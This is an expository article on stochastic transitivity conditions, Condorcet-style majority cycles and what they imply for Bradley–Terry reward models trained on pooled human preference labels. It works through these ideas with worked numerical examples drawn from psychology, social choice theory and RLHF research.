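# Stochastic transitivity violations and majority cycles as evidence of mixed preferences

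## Pairwise judgments and the three levels at which a cycle can appear

A pairwise judgment is a choice between two options, such as which of two applicants to hire or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have worked with such judgments since at least the 1920s, in part because people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list. But the judgments may form a cycle. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three results. This can happen even when each member of the group ranks the options consistently. Cycles can also come from individuals whose own preferences are circular, or from chance. Researchers check such data against a family of conditions from mathematical psychology called stochastic transitivity. Cycles have become more important in practice because AI developers train language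 models on pairwise judgments from many people, usually with a formula that cannot represent a cycle.

### Raters, rankings and proportions

A rater is whoever makes the judgments, such as a shopper, an experimental subject, or a language model acting as a judge. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) defines one of the field's central models for any individual, "whether human, animal, or LLM", and the other basic notions apply just as broadly.

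A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. Preferences are transitive if, for any three options, a rater who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Every ranking is transitive. Three options give three pairs, and a rater who must pick a winner in each pair can answer in eight ways. Six of these match the six possible rankings. The other two are cycles, one in each direction.

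Raters do not always give the same answer when they face the same choice again. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore defined preference through probabilities. P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and in a forced choice P(A over B) and P(B over A) add up to 1. On Tversky's definition, a rater prefers A to B when P(A over B) is greater than one half. Much of the later dispute over cyclic preferences is about whether preference should be defined this way.

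When many raters judge the same pair, the usual summary is the pooled proportion, the share of judgments that favour one option. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, works through an example in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, and 26 students had no preference. If half of those 26 count for each side, London's pooled proportion is 0.66. It would be the same whether two thirds of the students firmly wanted London and the rest firmly wanted Paris, or every student leaned mildly towards London and would have picked it two times in three.

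### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise judgments into a scale. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it takes its name, did so independently in 1952. Each option gets one positive number, its strength s, and

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, and B beats C with probability 2/3, both about 0.67. These are odds of 2 to 1, and they multiply to give odds of 4 to 1 that A beats C, a probability of 0.80. Most software works with the logarithm of the strength, called the score, which here is about 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The choice probability is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. Two raters may therefore give identical answers even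 if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

No set of strengths can yield a cycle. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, so A must also beat C more than half the time. A single scale can reverse a direct result even where there is no cycle, because it has to fit all the comparisons at once. In the Vienna data, which had fifteen comparisons, St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 to 134, but Barcelona came out slightly ahead when Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The two universities were so close that the reversal hardly matters.

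A reward model scores a language model's responses so that a developer can train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. The developer adds a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. For each label, the reward model scores the response the rater chose and the one they rejected, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. If the two responses score 1.39 and 0.69, the loss is 0.41 when the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.10 when they chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

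The labels come from many people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each task, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparisons within a task cannot form a cycle because they all come from one ranking. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The loss function includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not who made the choice, so a response gets the same score whoever reads it.

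That is harmless if the raters want roughly the same things. The InstructGPT team trained reward models on four fifths of its contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors used for training and 69.6% on the others. This small drop is evidence against large differences between the groups, but only weak evidence against differences within each group, which a comparison of group averages would miss. The team had also selected its contractors with a screening test.

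Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the choice probabilities in the data, even when one score per response cannot fit them exactly. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair occurs. If one score per response does fit the pooled probabilities, the approximation is exact. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, with equally many labels on each pair. Every option then wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a probability of one half for each of these wins instead of two thirds.

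*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even if a developer cares only about which response wins each pair and not about the margins, a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The argument above about scores shows why a cycle makes this impossible. If there is no cycle and there are no ties, one response in any finite set beats all the others. That response can be given the highest score and removed, and the same step can be repeated with the rest. Matching the margins as well requires more than the absence of cycles. Proportions of 0.67 for A over B, 0.67 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C contain no cycle, but they violate the Bradley–Terry model, which requires 0.80 for the last pair.

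### Three places to look for a cycle

So far "cycle" has meant three things: one rater's answers in a single pass through the three questions, one rater's choice probabilities over many passes, and the majorities in a pool of raters.

A cycle in a single pass is weak evidence of anything. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will produce a cycle in a quarter of passes, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Someone who firmly ranks A over B over C, but has an independent 10% chance of slipping on each question, will produce a cycle in 9% of passes, mostly by slipping only on the comparison between A and C.

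Over many repetitions, a rater with one firm ranking who errs less than half the time on each question still picks the higher-ranked option in most trials of every pair, so the choice probabilities do not form a cycle. Tversky therefore held that inconsistency alone could not explain a cycle in choice probabilities. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, respond with a story about a dissertation advisor whose student offers her each pair of three meeting places 30 times. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times each. By Tversky's definition her preferences are cyclic. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building on each of those days, so on any given day she has a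 transitive ranking by distance.

Pooling averages again, this time over people, and averaging can create or hide cycles. The table gives four arrangements of three options in which nobody makes random errors. "ABC" means A is ranked first and C last. The "forward cycle" is A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the "reverse cycle" reverses all three answers.

| Who answers, and how | Cycle in single passes? | Cycle in a rater's choice probabilities? | Cycle in the pooled majority? |
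|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters with fixed rankings: ABC, BCA and CAB | No | No | Yes, 2/3 on each pair |
| Raters who all switch evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB | No | Yes, 2/3 on each pair | Yes, 2/3 on each pair |
| Raters who all switch evenly among ABC, the forward cycle and the reverse cycle | Yes, in two passes out of three | No | No; the majorities follow ABC, 2/3 on each pair |
| Three raters with fixed answers: one ABC, one forward cycle, one reverse cycle | Yes, for two of the three | Yes, for two of the three | No; the majorities follow ABC, 2/3 on each pair |

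Raters who each hold one of three different rankings produce the same pooled proportions as raters who all drift among those rankings. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the case of raters who alternate between ABC and the two cycles. Their pooled result looks entirely transitive, although two thirds of the underlying preference patterns are circular. The three levels are sure to agree only when there is no variation to average over. If a rater answers identically on every pass, their choice probabilities match any single pass, and if all raters have the same choice probabilities, the pooled proportions match each rater's.

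More repetitions of the same three questions do not by themselves solve the problem. In an earlier paper Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, sets two imaginary raters side by side, each with 100 passes. One rater follows ABC in 33 passes, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The other gives the forward cycle 66 times and the reverse cycle 34 times, and never once answers transitively. Their choice proportions are almost the same:

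| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass transitive | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every pass a cycle | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The difference is clear in the full answer patterns but almost disappears when the answers to each question are averaged separately. Birnbaum advises analysing the patterns, which requires a record of which answers came from the same rater in the same pass. Tversky's data do not survive in that form.

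### What could lie behind a pooled cycle

A majority cycle in pooled data has at least five candidate explanations:

- Sampling noise: the true proportions contain no cycle, but with few labels one of the majorities has come out the wrong way by chance.
- Differing tastes: each rater has a consistent ranking, and the rankings differ in such a way that the majorities form a circle, as in Condorcet's paradox from the theory of voting.
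- Changes of mind: the same rater follows one ranking at one time and another ranking later, like the advisor with her three classrooms.
- Hard comparisons: some pairs are hard to judge whatever the gap in value, so their proportions sit close to one half, where a small disturbance can tip the majority.
- Cyclic preferences: individual raters have preferences that go round in a circle even after allowance for error.

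Regenwetter and colleagues point out that choice probabilities near one half are especially prone to spurious majority cycles, so sampling noise is more likely to produce one when the comparison is hard. Misreadings and slips of the finger also raise this risk because they pull every proportion towards one half.

Tversky gives a sensible-looking hiring rule that produces cyclic preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer ignores IQ differences of three points or less and in those cases hires the more experienced applicant. Suppose applicants x, y and z have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and x is the most experienced and z the least. The employer chooses x over y and y over z because of experience, but chooses z over x because their IQs differ by four points.

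*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, lists intransitive preferences and differences between annotators as two separate ways in which data can violate the Bradley–Terry model. The two can look alike in pooled data, but they call for different responses. If raters differ but each has a ranking, a scalar reward can still represent each rater by giving higher numbers to whatever that rater ranks higher. The problem is fitting one set of scores to all of them. A developer could instead fit separate scores for different people or groups, or choose openly whose ranking should count. A scalar reward can also represent the advisor's preferences if the model is given the day as an input.

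No reward can represent this employer's choices, because it would have to place x above y, y above z and z above x. Tversky notes that transitivity is necessary for any scale that gives preferred options higher numbers, and for a finite set of options it is also sufficient. Fitting a separate model to the employer's choices alone would not help, because the cycle occurs within one person's choices on one afternoon.

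## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

The ordinary definition of transitivity has no place for a rater who picks A over B nine times in ten. Stochastic transitivity restates the idea for choice probabilities. Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Mathematical psychologists have proposed three rules for how often the rater should then choose A over C:

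- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): P(A over C) is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): P(A over C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): P(A over C) is at least the larger of the other two probabilities.

If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8, P(A over C) must be at least 0.5 under WST, 0.6 under MST and 0.8 under SST. So SST implies MST, and MST implies WST. Each condition must hold for every three options, in every order that meets the premise. Checking the conditions on log-odds, with zero in place of one half, gives the same result as checking them on probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends this to any symmetric, increasing link between the two scales.

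Tversky called WST "the most general probabilistic version of transitivity", and it is the condition most closely tied to cycles. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) restates it as requiring the majority relation to be transitive, which gives a ranking with possible ties. When no pair is exactly tied, WST fails if and only if there is a majority cycle. This equivalence holds for longer cycles too, because three of the options in any longer cycle also form a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

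MST and SST each have a stricter version that treats equal probabilities differently. MST as defined above allows probabilities of 0.8 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. The slightly stricter version in He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility* does not, because it requires P(A over C) to be greater than the smaller of the first two probabilities unless all three are equal. He and Natenzon acknowledge that no finite amount of data could tell the two versions apart, but their main theorem needs the stricter one. The stricter version of SST requires P(A over C) to be greater than the larger of the first two probabilities when both are above one half.

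The table runs four sets of probabilities through the conditions.

| Source of the numbers | A over B | B over C | A over C | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, strengths 4, 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Female frogs choosing between male calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Invented example | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
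| Equal numbers of raters ranking ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The frog figures come from a 2015 experiment by Lea and Ryan, with the calls relabelled so that A is the most popular. He and Natenzon use the invented example to argue that WST is too weak, because it permits a rater who nearly always picks A over B and B over C to choose almost at random between A and C.

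### The utility model behind each condition

Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that the stricter version of SST is equivalent to simple scalability. This means that a single scale gives each option a number, and P(A over B) is fully determined by the numbers for A and B. It goes up if A's number rises and down if B's does. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives a short proof using a property called substitutability. This property holds when A is chosen over B at least half the time exactly when A is chosen over each third option at least as often as B is. The scale is built by picking one reference option and scoring every option by its probability of being chosen over it. Substitutability guarantees that any other reference option would put the options in the same order.

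Plain SST falls just short of this. In an example that Ryan adapts, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. This satisfies SST because the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of the other two. But B and C do equally well against A, so scoring them by their results against A gives them the same score, even though B beats C two times in three. For a finite set of options, plain SST is equivalent to the existence of a scale on which a higher option does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent, but not always better.

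Bradley–Terry satisfies SST, and so does Thurstone's model when all options have the same variance. Both make the choice probability an increasing function of the difference between two scores. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the difference between A and C is at least as large as the other two differences, so P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C).

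Bradley–Terry also implies much that SST does not. Luce showed in 1959 that, if no choice probability is zero and answers are independent, choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula if and only if the forward and reverse cycles are equally likely for any three options. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, each cycle has a probability of 4/45, or about 9%.

In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give an example that satisfies SST but that no function of score differences can fit. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always chooses the more economical car if the two differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score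 gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 always beats car 4.

A bigger worry about SST is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. In an example that the statistician L. J. Savage adapted from the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would immediately take it over the plain bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time, SST requires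 the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. MST, as He and Natenzon define it, requires only that the child do so more than half the time.

He and Natenzon describe two experiments with this pattern. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and each won half the time against the other. A third, slightly larger than both, won 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape but only 67% against the other. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 Caltech undergraduates so that the student was roughly indifferent between them. A new lottery that was plainly better than the low-risk one beat it 95% of the time, but beat the high-risk one only 78% of the time. Both sets of results violate SST and satisfy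 MST. Because the lotteries were adjusted for each student, the even split between the original two was not an average of students who liked risk and students who disliked it. The rectangle results, however, could have come from inmates who each consistently overrated a particular shape.

The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, makes room for comparison difficulty:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) ).

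Here u is utility, F is an increasing function that maps a ratio of zero to a probability of one half, and d(A, B) is how hard A and B are to compare. For a given gap in utility, a harder comparison brings the choice probability closer to one half. The model requires d to behave like a distance, meaning that it is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C).

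This implies MST for the same reason that a driver's average speed can't be lower than the speed on the slower leg. Utility gaps correspond to miles and d to hours. The miles from A to C are the sum of the miles on the two legs, and the hours are at most the sum of the hours, so the speed from A to C is at least the speed on the slower leg. If the two legs have different speeds, the speed from A to C is strictly higher than the slower one, which explains He and Natenzon's rule about equal probabilities.

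Their theorem adds the converse, that any choice probabilities over a finite set of options fit the moderate utility formula if they satisfy MST. In the proof, they number the options by their place in the majority order and use these numbers as utilities. The distance between two options that are not tied is the gap between their numbers, multiplied by a factor that grows as the choice probability gets closer to one half. MST ensures that they can choose the factors so that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

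Several standard models are special cases, including the general form of Thurstone's model. In that model, each option has a momentary value drawn from a normal distribution, and the rater picks the option whose value is higher at the time. The mean of the distribution is the option's utility, and d(A, B) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. If the values are uncorrelated and have equal variances, d is the same for every pair and doesn't affect the order of the probabilities, so SST holds.

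WST is equivalent to the weak utility model, which has the same formula but drops the triangle inequality. This holds because WST supplies a ranking, any numbers that respect the ranking can serve as utilities, and a modeller can then choose each pair's difficulty separately to give the right probability. The difficulties chosen this way can be strange. To fit 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 with evenly spaced utilities and a logistic F, the modeller has to make A and C about 147 times as hard to compare as A and B, or B and C.

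### How much each condition rules out

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) calculates the share of all possible choice probabilities that satisfies each condition, using simulation for MST with four and five options.

| Number of options | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

If someone draws the three pairwise probabilities for three options at random, all eight patterns of majorities are equally likely. Six of them are rankings, so WST holds 75% of the time. Within the ranking ABC, each of the three probabilities is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest. SST holds only if P(A over C) is the largest, and MST fails only if it is the smallest, so each happens a third of the time.

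Satisfying WST with three options is therefore weak evidence for it, since random numbers would pass three times in four. Satisfying SST with five options would be strong evidence for a single scale. These shares only roughly indicate how hard a real test is, because people's choices are not random numbers and some experimenters pick options they expect to produce cycles. The evidence on SST is mixed. A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, cited by He and Natenzon, found frequent violations, while Ballinger and Wilcox concluded in 1997, as quoted by Shah and colleagues, that "SST usually survives scrutiny."

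A stricter condition also makes it easier to estimate probabilities from few data. Shah and colleagues study how accurately all the choice probabilities among n options can be estimated when each pair is compared only once. A single comparison is weak evidence of whether a probability is 0.6 or 0.9. But under SST, the probability of beating any given opponent never rises as one goes down the ranking, so results for neighbouring options provide information about each other. With the best estimator, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n even in the worst case, nearly as fast as under Bradley–Terry. The estimator they use to prove this searches through every possible ranking, which is impractical for large n. For a faster method, they prove only an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n.

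When each pair is compared only once, the worst-case error under MST or WST stays above a fixed level however many options there are. Suppose the options are numbered from best to worst, each odd-numbered option can beat each even-numbered option below it with any probability between one half and one, and all other pairs are practically tied. For an odd-numbered option A, an even-numbered option C below it, and any option B in between, A and B are practically tied if B is odd-numbered, and B and C are practically tied if B is even-numbered. Either way the smaller of the two probabilities is about one half, so MST places almost no restriction on P(A over C). About a quarter of all pairs are free in this way, and the probability for each has to be estimated from its single comparison because the other comparisons give no information about it. With many comparisons of every pair, the observed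 proportions are accurate without any assumption about transitivity.

Models of pairwise comparisons can assume other kinds of structure instead of transitivity. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) uses an approximately low-rank model, in which a few hidden factors account for most of the pattern of results. In the version that best predicts matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, more than 70% of triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. A triple counts as a violation if A beats C at least as often as A beats B, even though C beats B more than half the time. This violates substitutability and can happen without a cycle.

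### What a violation shows about one rater and about a pool

Suppose a researcher knows one rater's choice probabilities exactly, without sampling noise. A violation of SST refutes Bradley–Terry, equal-variance Thurstone and every other model in which the choice probability depends only on two positions on a scale. The rater could still have a ranking but find some comparisons harder than others. A violation of MST also shows that comparison difficulty cannot behave like a distance, but even then the rater could have a ranking.

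If WST fails, the rater can't have a fixed ranking and choose the higher-ranked option in every pair at least half the time, even if some pairs are harder to compare than others. But a WST violation doesn't show that the rater's preferences are ever cyclic. In the story by Regenwetter and colleagues, the dissertation advisor's choices over a whole term violate WST, although she has a ranking on each day.

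With pooled data, even the inference from SST fails, because an average of raters who all satisfy a condition need not satisfy it. In the example of the bicycles and the pony, suppose now that there are many children and none of them hesitates. Five in ten rank the bicycle with the bell first, the plain bicycle second and the pony last. One in ten puts the pony between the two bicycles, and four in ten put the pony first and the plain bicycle last. The pooled proportions are 1.0 for the bell over the plain bicycle, 0.5 for the plain bicycle over the pony and 0.6 for the bell over the pony. These violate SST, although each child's own choices satisfy it. Treating the pool as a single child would lead to the wrong conclusion that bicycles and ponies are hard to compare.

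Pooled proportions can also mislead when they satisfy the conditions. The earlier pool of one ABC rater and two raters with opposite cycles satisfies WST, MST and the plain version of SST.

WST can fail in a pool of two raters who both satisfy it. In Si's example, the first rater chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.4 and A over C with probability 0.1, which gives the ranking CAB. The second rater's probabilities are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives BCA. The averaged probabilities are 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.9 for C over A, and they form a majority cycle.

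## How raters with consistent rankings produce a majority cycle

Si's two raters both waver, but a pool of raters can produce a majority cycle even when each rater is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the standard example in 1785. One third of the raters rank three options ABC, one third rank them BCA and one third rank them CAB. The ABC and CAB raters prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Likewise, the ABC and BCA raters make B beat C, and the BCA and CAB raters make C beat A, each by two to one. Any two groups agree on exactly one pair, and they outvote the third group on that pair. This result is called Condorcet's paradox.

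The groups don't have to be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies the example to people who label data for language models and lets the groups' shares vary. A cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the pool. If 45% of raters rank the options ABC, 35% BCA and 20% CAB, then A beats B with 65%, B beats C with 80% and C beats A with 55%. If one group makes up more than half of the pool, the majority agrees with that group's ranking on every pair.

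A real pool will usually contain all six rankings. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, gives a test for this case, which he credits to Nicholas Miller. An ABC rater and a CBA rater disagree about every pair, so removing both of them leaves every winner unchanged. After all such opposites have cancelled out, at most three rankings remain. The majorities form a cycle if and only if these are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverses of all three, and each accounts for less than half of the raters who are left. Here is the test on an invented pool of 100 raters:

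| Ranking | Raters | Reverse ranking | Raters | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | CBA | 10 | 20 ABC |
| BCA | 25 | ACB | 10 | 15 BCA |
| CAB | 20 | BAC | 5 | 15 CAB |

Each group has fewer than 25 of the 50 remaining raters, so there is a majority cycle. In the full pool, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. When each rater has a fixed ranking of three options, every majority cycle is therefore Condorcet's example with some opposing raters added.

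### McGarvey's theorem

More options allow many more patterns of majorities, and McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that consistent raters can produce all of them. For any list of pairwise winners, some group of people with strict rankings would produce that list by majority vote.

His construction adds two raters for each pair. Suppose there are four options and we want A to beat B. One new rater ranks them ABCD and the other DCAB. Both put A above B, but they disagree about every other pair, so together they add two votes to A's margin over B and leave the other margins unchanged. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) works through this four-option case. Repeating the step for each pair produces all the desired majorities. For a cycle of three options, the six raters are two copies each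 of ABC, BCA and CAB, the same rankings as in Condorcet's example.

So a researcher who knows only which option won each pair can never rule out that every rater has a consistent ranking. In McGarvey's construction each majority wins by two votes, so with ten options and 90 raters every result is 46 to 44. Consistent rankings limit how strong a cycle can be, so a researcher who also knows the margins can rule out that every rater has one if the cycle exceeds that limit.

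The number of raters also limits which patterns of majority preference are possible. Two raters can never produce a majority cycle because a majority of two is unanimity, as Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) note in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. Three raters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) checked by computer that five raters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, and found patterns on 22 options that five raters cannot produce. These limits are too loose to help much with preference data. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses per task, and five people ranking the same nine responses could produce any pattern of majorities.

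### What a majority cycle rules out

If all raters had the same choice probabilities, and these satisfied WST, the pooled proportions from unlimited labels would satisfy it too and could not form a cycle. So if a majority cycle would persist with unlimited labels from the same raters, then the raters' choice probabilities differ, at least one rater violates WST, or both.

A majority cycle alone doesn't show whether the raters differ, have cyclic preferences, or change their rankings over time. Condorcet's three groups produce a cycle because their rankings differ, though each group satisfies WST. A pool of identical copies of Tversky's employer, who ignores small differences in IQ, would also produce a cycle. So would a pool of identical copies of the dissertation advisor, whose ranking changes from day to day. A researcher who showed that the raters were all alike would still have to find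 out whether their preferences were cyclic or changeable.

If every rater satisfies WST, a cycle supports the stronger conclusion that at least two raters lean in opposite directions on some pair, unless some raters are exactly evenly split on a pair. Raters who lean the same way on every pair cannot produce a cycle, because averaging their choice probabilities preserves the direction they share. This holds even if some lean more weakly than others, so differences in carelessness or confidence are not enough to produce a cycle.

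This holds no matter who labels which pair, but a cycle is easier to produce when different raters label different pairs. For example, half of the raters might rank ABC and the other half CBA. If the ABC raters happen to label every A–B and B–C comparison, and the CBA raters label every A–C comparison, the pooled data contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all unanimously. The rest of this section assumes that each pair gets the same mix of raters.

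### Disagreement without a cycle

The absence of a cycle does not show that raters agree. If a pool consists of two groups, each with a fixed ranking, the larger group decides every pair on which they differ, so the majority preferences follow its ranking. This is true even if 51% rank ABC and 49% rank CBA, and the two groups disagree on every pair. If the groups are equal in size, the pairs on which they differ are tied, and there is still no cycle.

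Larger numbers of groups can also avoid cycles if their disagreements have a common structure. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie in order along a line, as short, medium and long answers to the same question do. Each rater has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Whatever their favourite, no rater ranks the medium answer last.

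If no rater ranks the medium answer last, there can be no majority cycle. In a cycle among the short, medium and long answers, either the short or the long one must beat the medium one. Suppose the short one does. The majority who prefer short to medium must then rank long last, so they all hold the ranking short, medium, long. The majority preference on every pair therefore follows that ranking, which rules out a cycle. The same argument applies if the long answer beats the medium one.

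Raters can be badly divided even when their preferences are single-peaked. Suppose that 45% rank short, medium, long, another 45% rank long, medium, short, and the remaining 10% put medium first. The medium answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45, although 90% of raters prefer another answer to it. Miller's test shows that the position of the middle option isn't special. In the cyclic rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each option appears once in each position, so a cycle cannot occur if there is an option that no rater ranks first, one that no rater ranks second, or one that no rater ranks last.

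Cycles can be rare even when some rankings are not single-peaked. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, cite a 1969 simulation by Richard Niemi, who found that the larger the share of voters with single-peaked rankings, the more likely the group was to have a transitive ordering. Most raters could therefore agree on the dimension along which the options differ, disagree completely about which end is better, and still rarely produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that raters have the same preferences.

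### Two noisy groups that form a cycle

Two groups cannot produce a cycle if their members always make the same choice between the same two options, but they can if those choices vary. Si's two raters produce one, although each of them violates MST, so their choice probabilities are rather odd. Two groups that each fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly can also produce a cycle.

Suppose that two thirds of the raters have scores of 1.695 for A, 0.847 for C and 0 for B. The remaining third have the opposite ranking and hold it much more firmly, with scores of 5.889 for B, 2.944 for C and 0 for A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the standard formula for pooling such raters, which averages their choice probabilities and not their scores:

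| | Share of raters | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, ranking ACB | 2/3 | 84.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Smaller group, ranking BCA | 1/3 | 0.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Whole pool | | 56.4% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

The pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This happens because the larger group has weak preferences in pairs that include C, while the smaller group has strong ones. In those pairs, the larger group picks its preferred option 70% of the time, 20 percentage points above an even split, and the smaller group picks its own 95% of the time, 45 points above. The smaller group has half as many members, but its margin over an even split is more than twice as large, so its preferred option narrowly wins both pairs.

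Both groups' scores for A and B are further apart than for the other two pairs. This raises the larger group's choice probability from 70% to 84.5%, but the smaller group was already at 95% and can gain less than five points, so it loses on this pair. The cycle requires both differing tastes and variable choices. If raters always chose the option they scored higher, the larger group would win all three pairs with two thirds of the vote, and if all raters belonged to the same group, there would be no cycle however noisy their choices were.

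The cycle is weak. If the smaller group were completely firm and slightly larger, at about 35% of the pool, all three majorities would be nearly 55%. The weakest majority cannot exceed that when C's score lies halfway between the other two in both groups, as it does here. The cycle would also be missing from a reward model's ranking. Dong and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to ranking them by their average share of wins. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, that average is 52.4% for A, 50.0% for C and 47.6% for B. The reward model would therefore reproduce the larger group's ranking and contradict the pool's majority on two of the three pairs.

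### How often cycles should occur

Social choice theorists usually begin by assuming an "impartial culture", in which every rater draws a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Three raters and three options give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. A cycle occurs only if the three raters hold ABC, BCA and CAB in some order, or the three reverse rankings in some order, which accounts for 12 combinations. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% as the number of raters grows.

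These figures are well below the 25% that would result if each of the three majorities were an independent coin toss, because each rater's three answers must be consistent with a single ranking.

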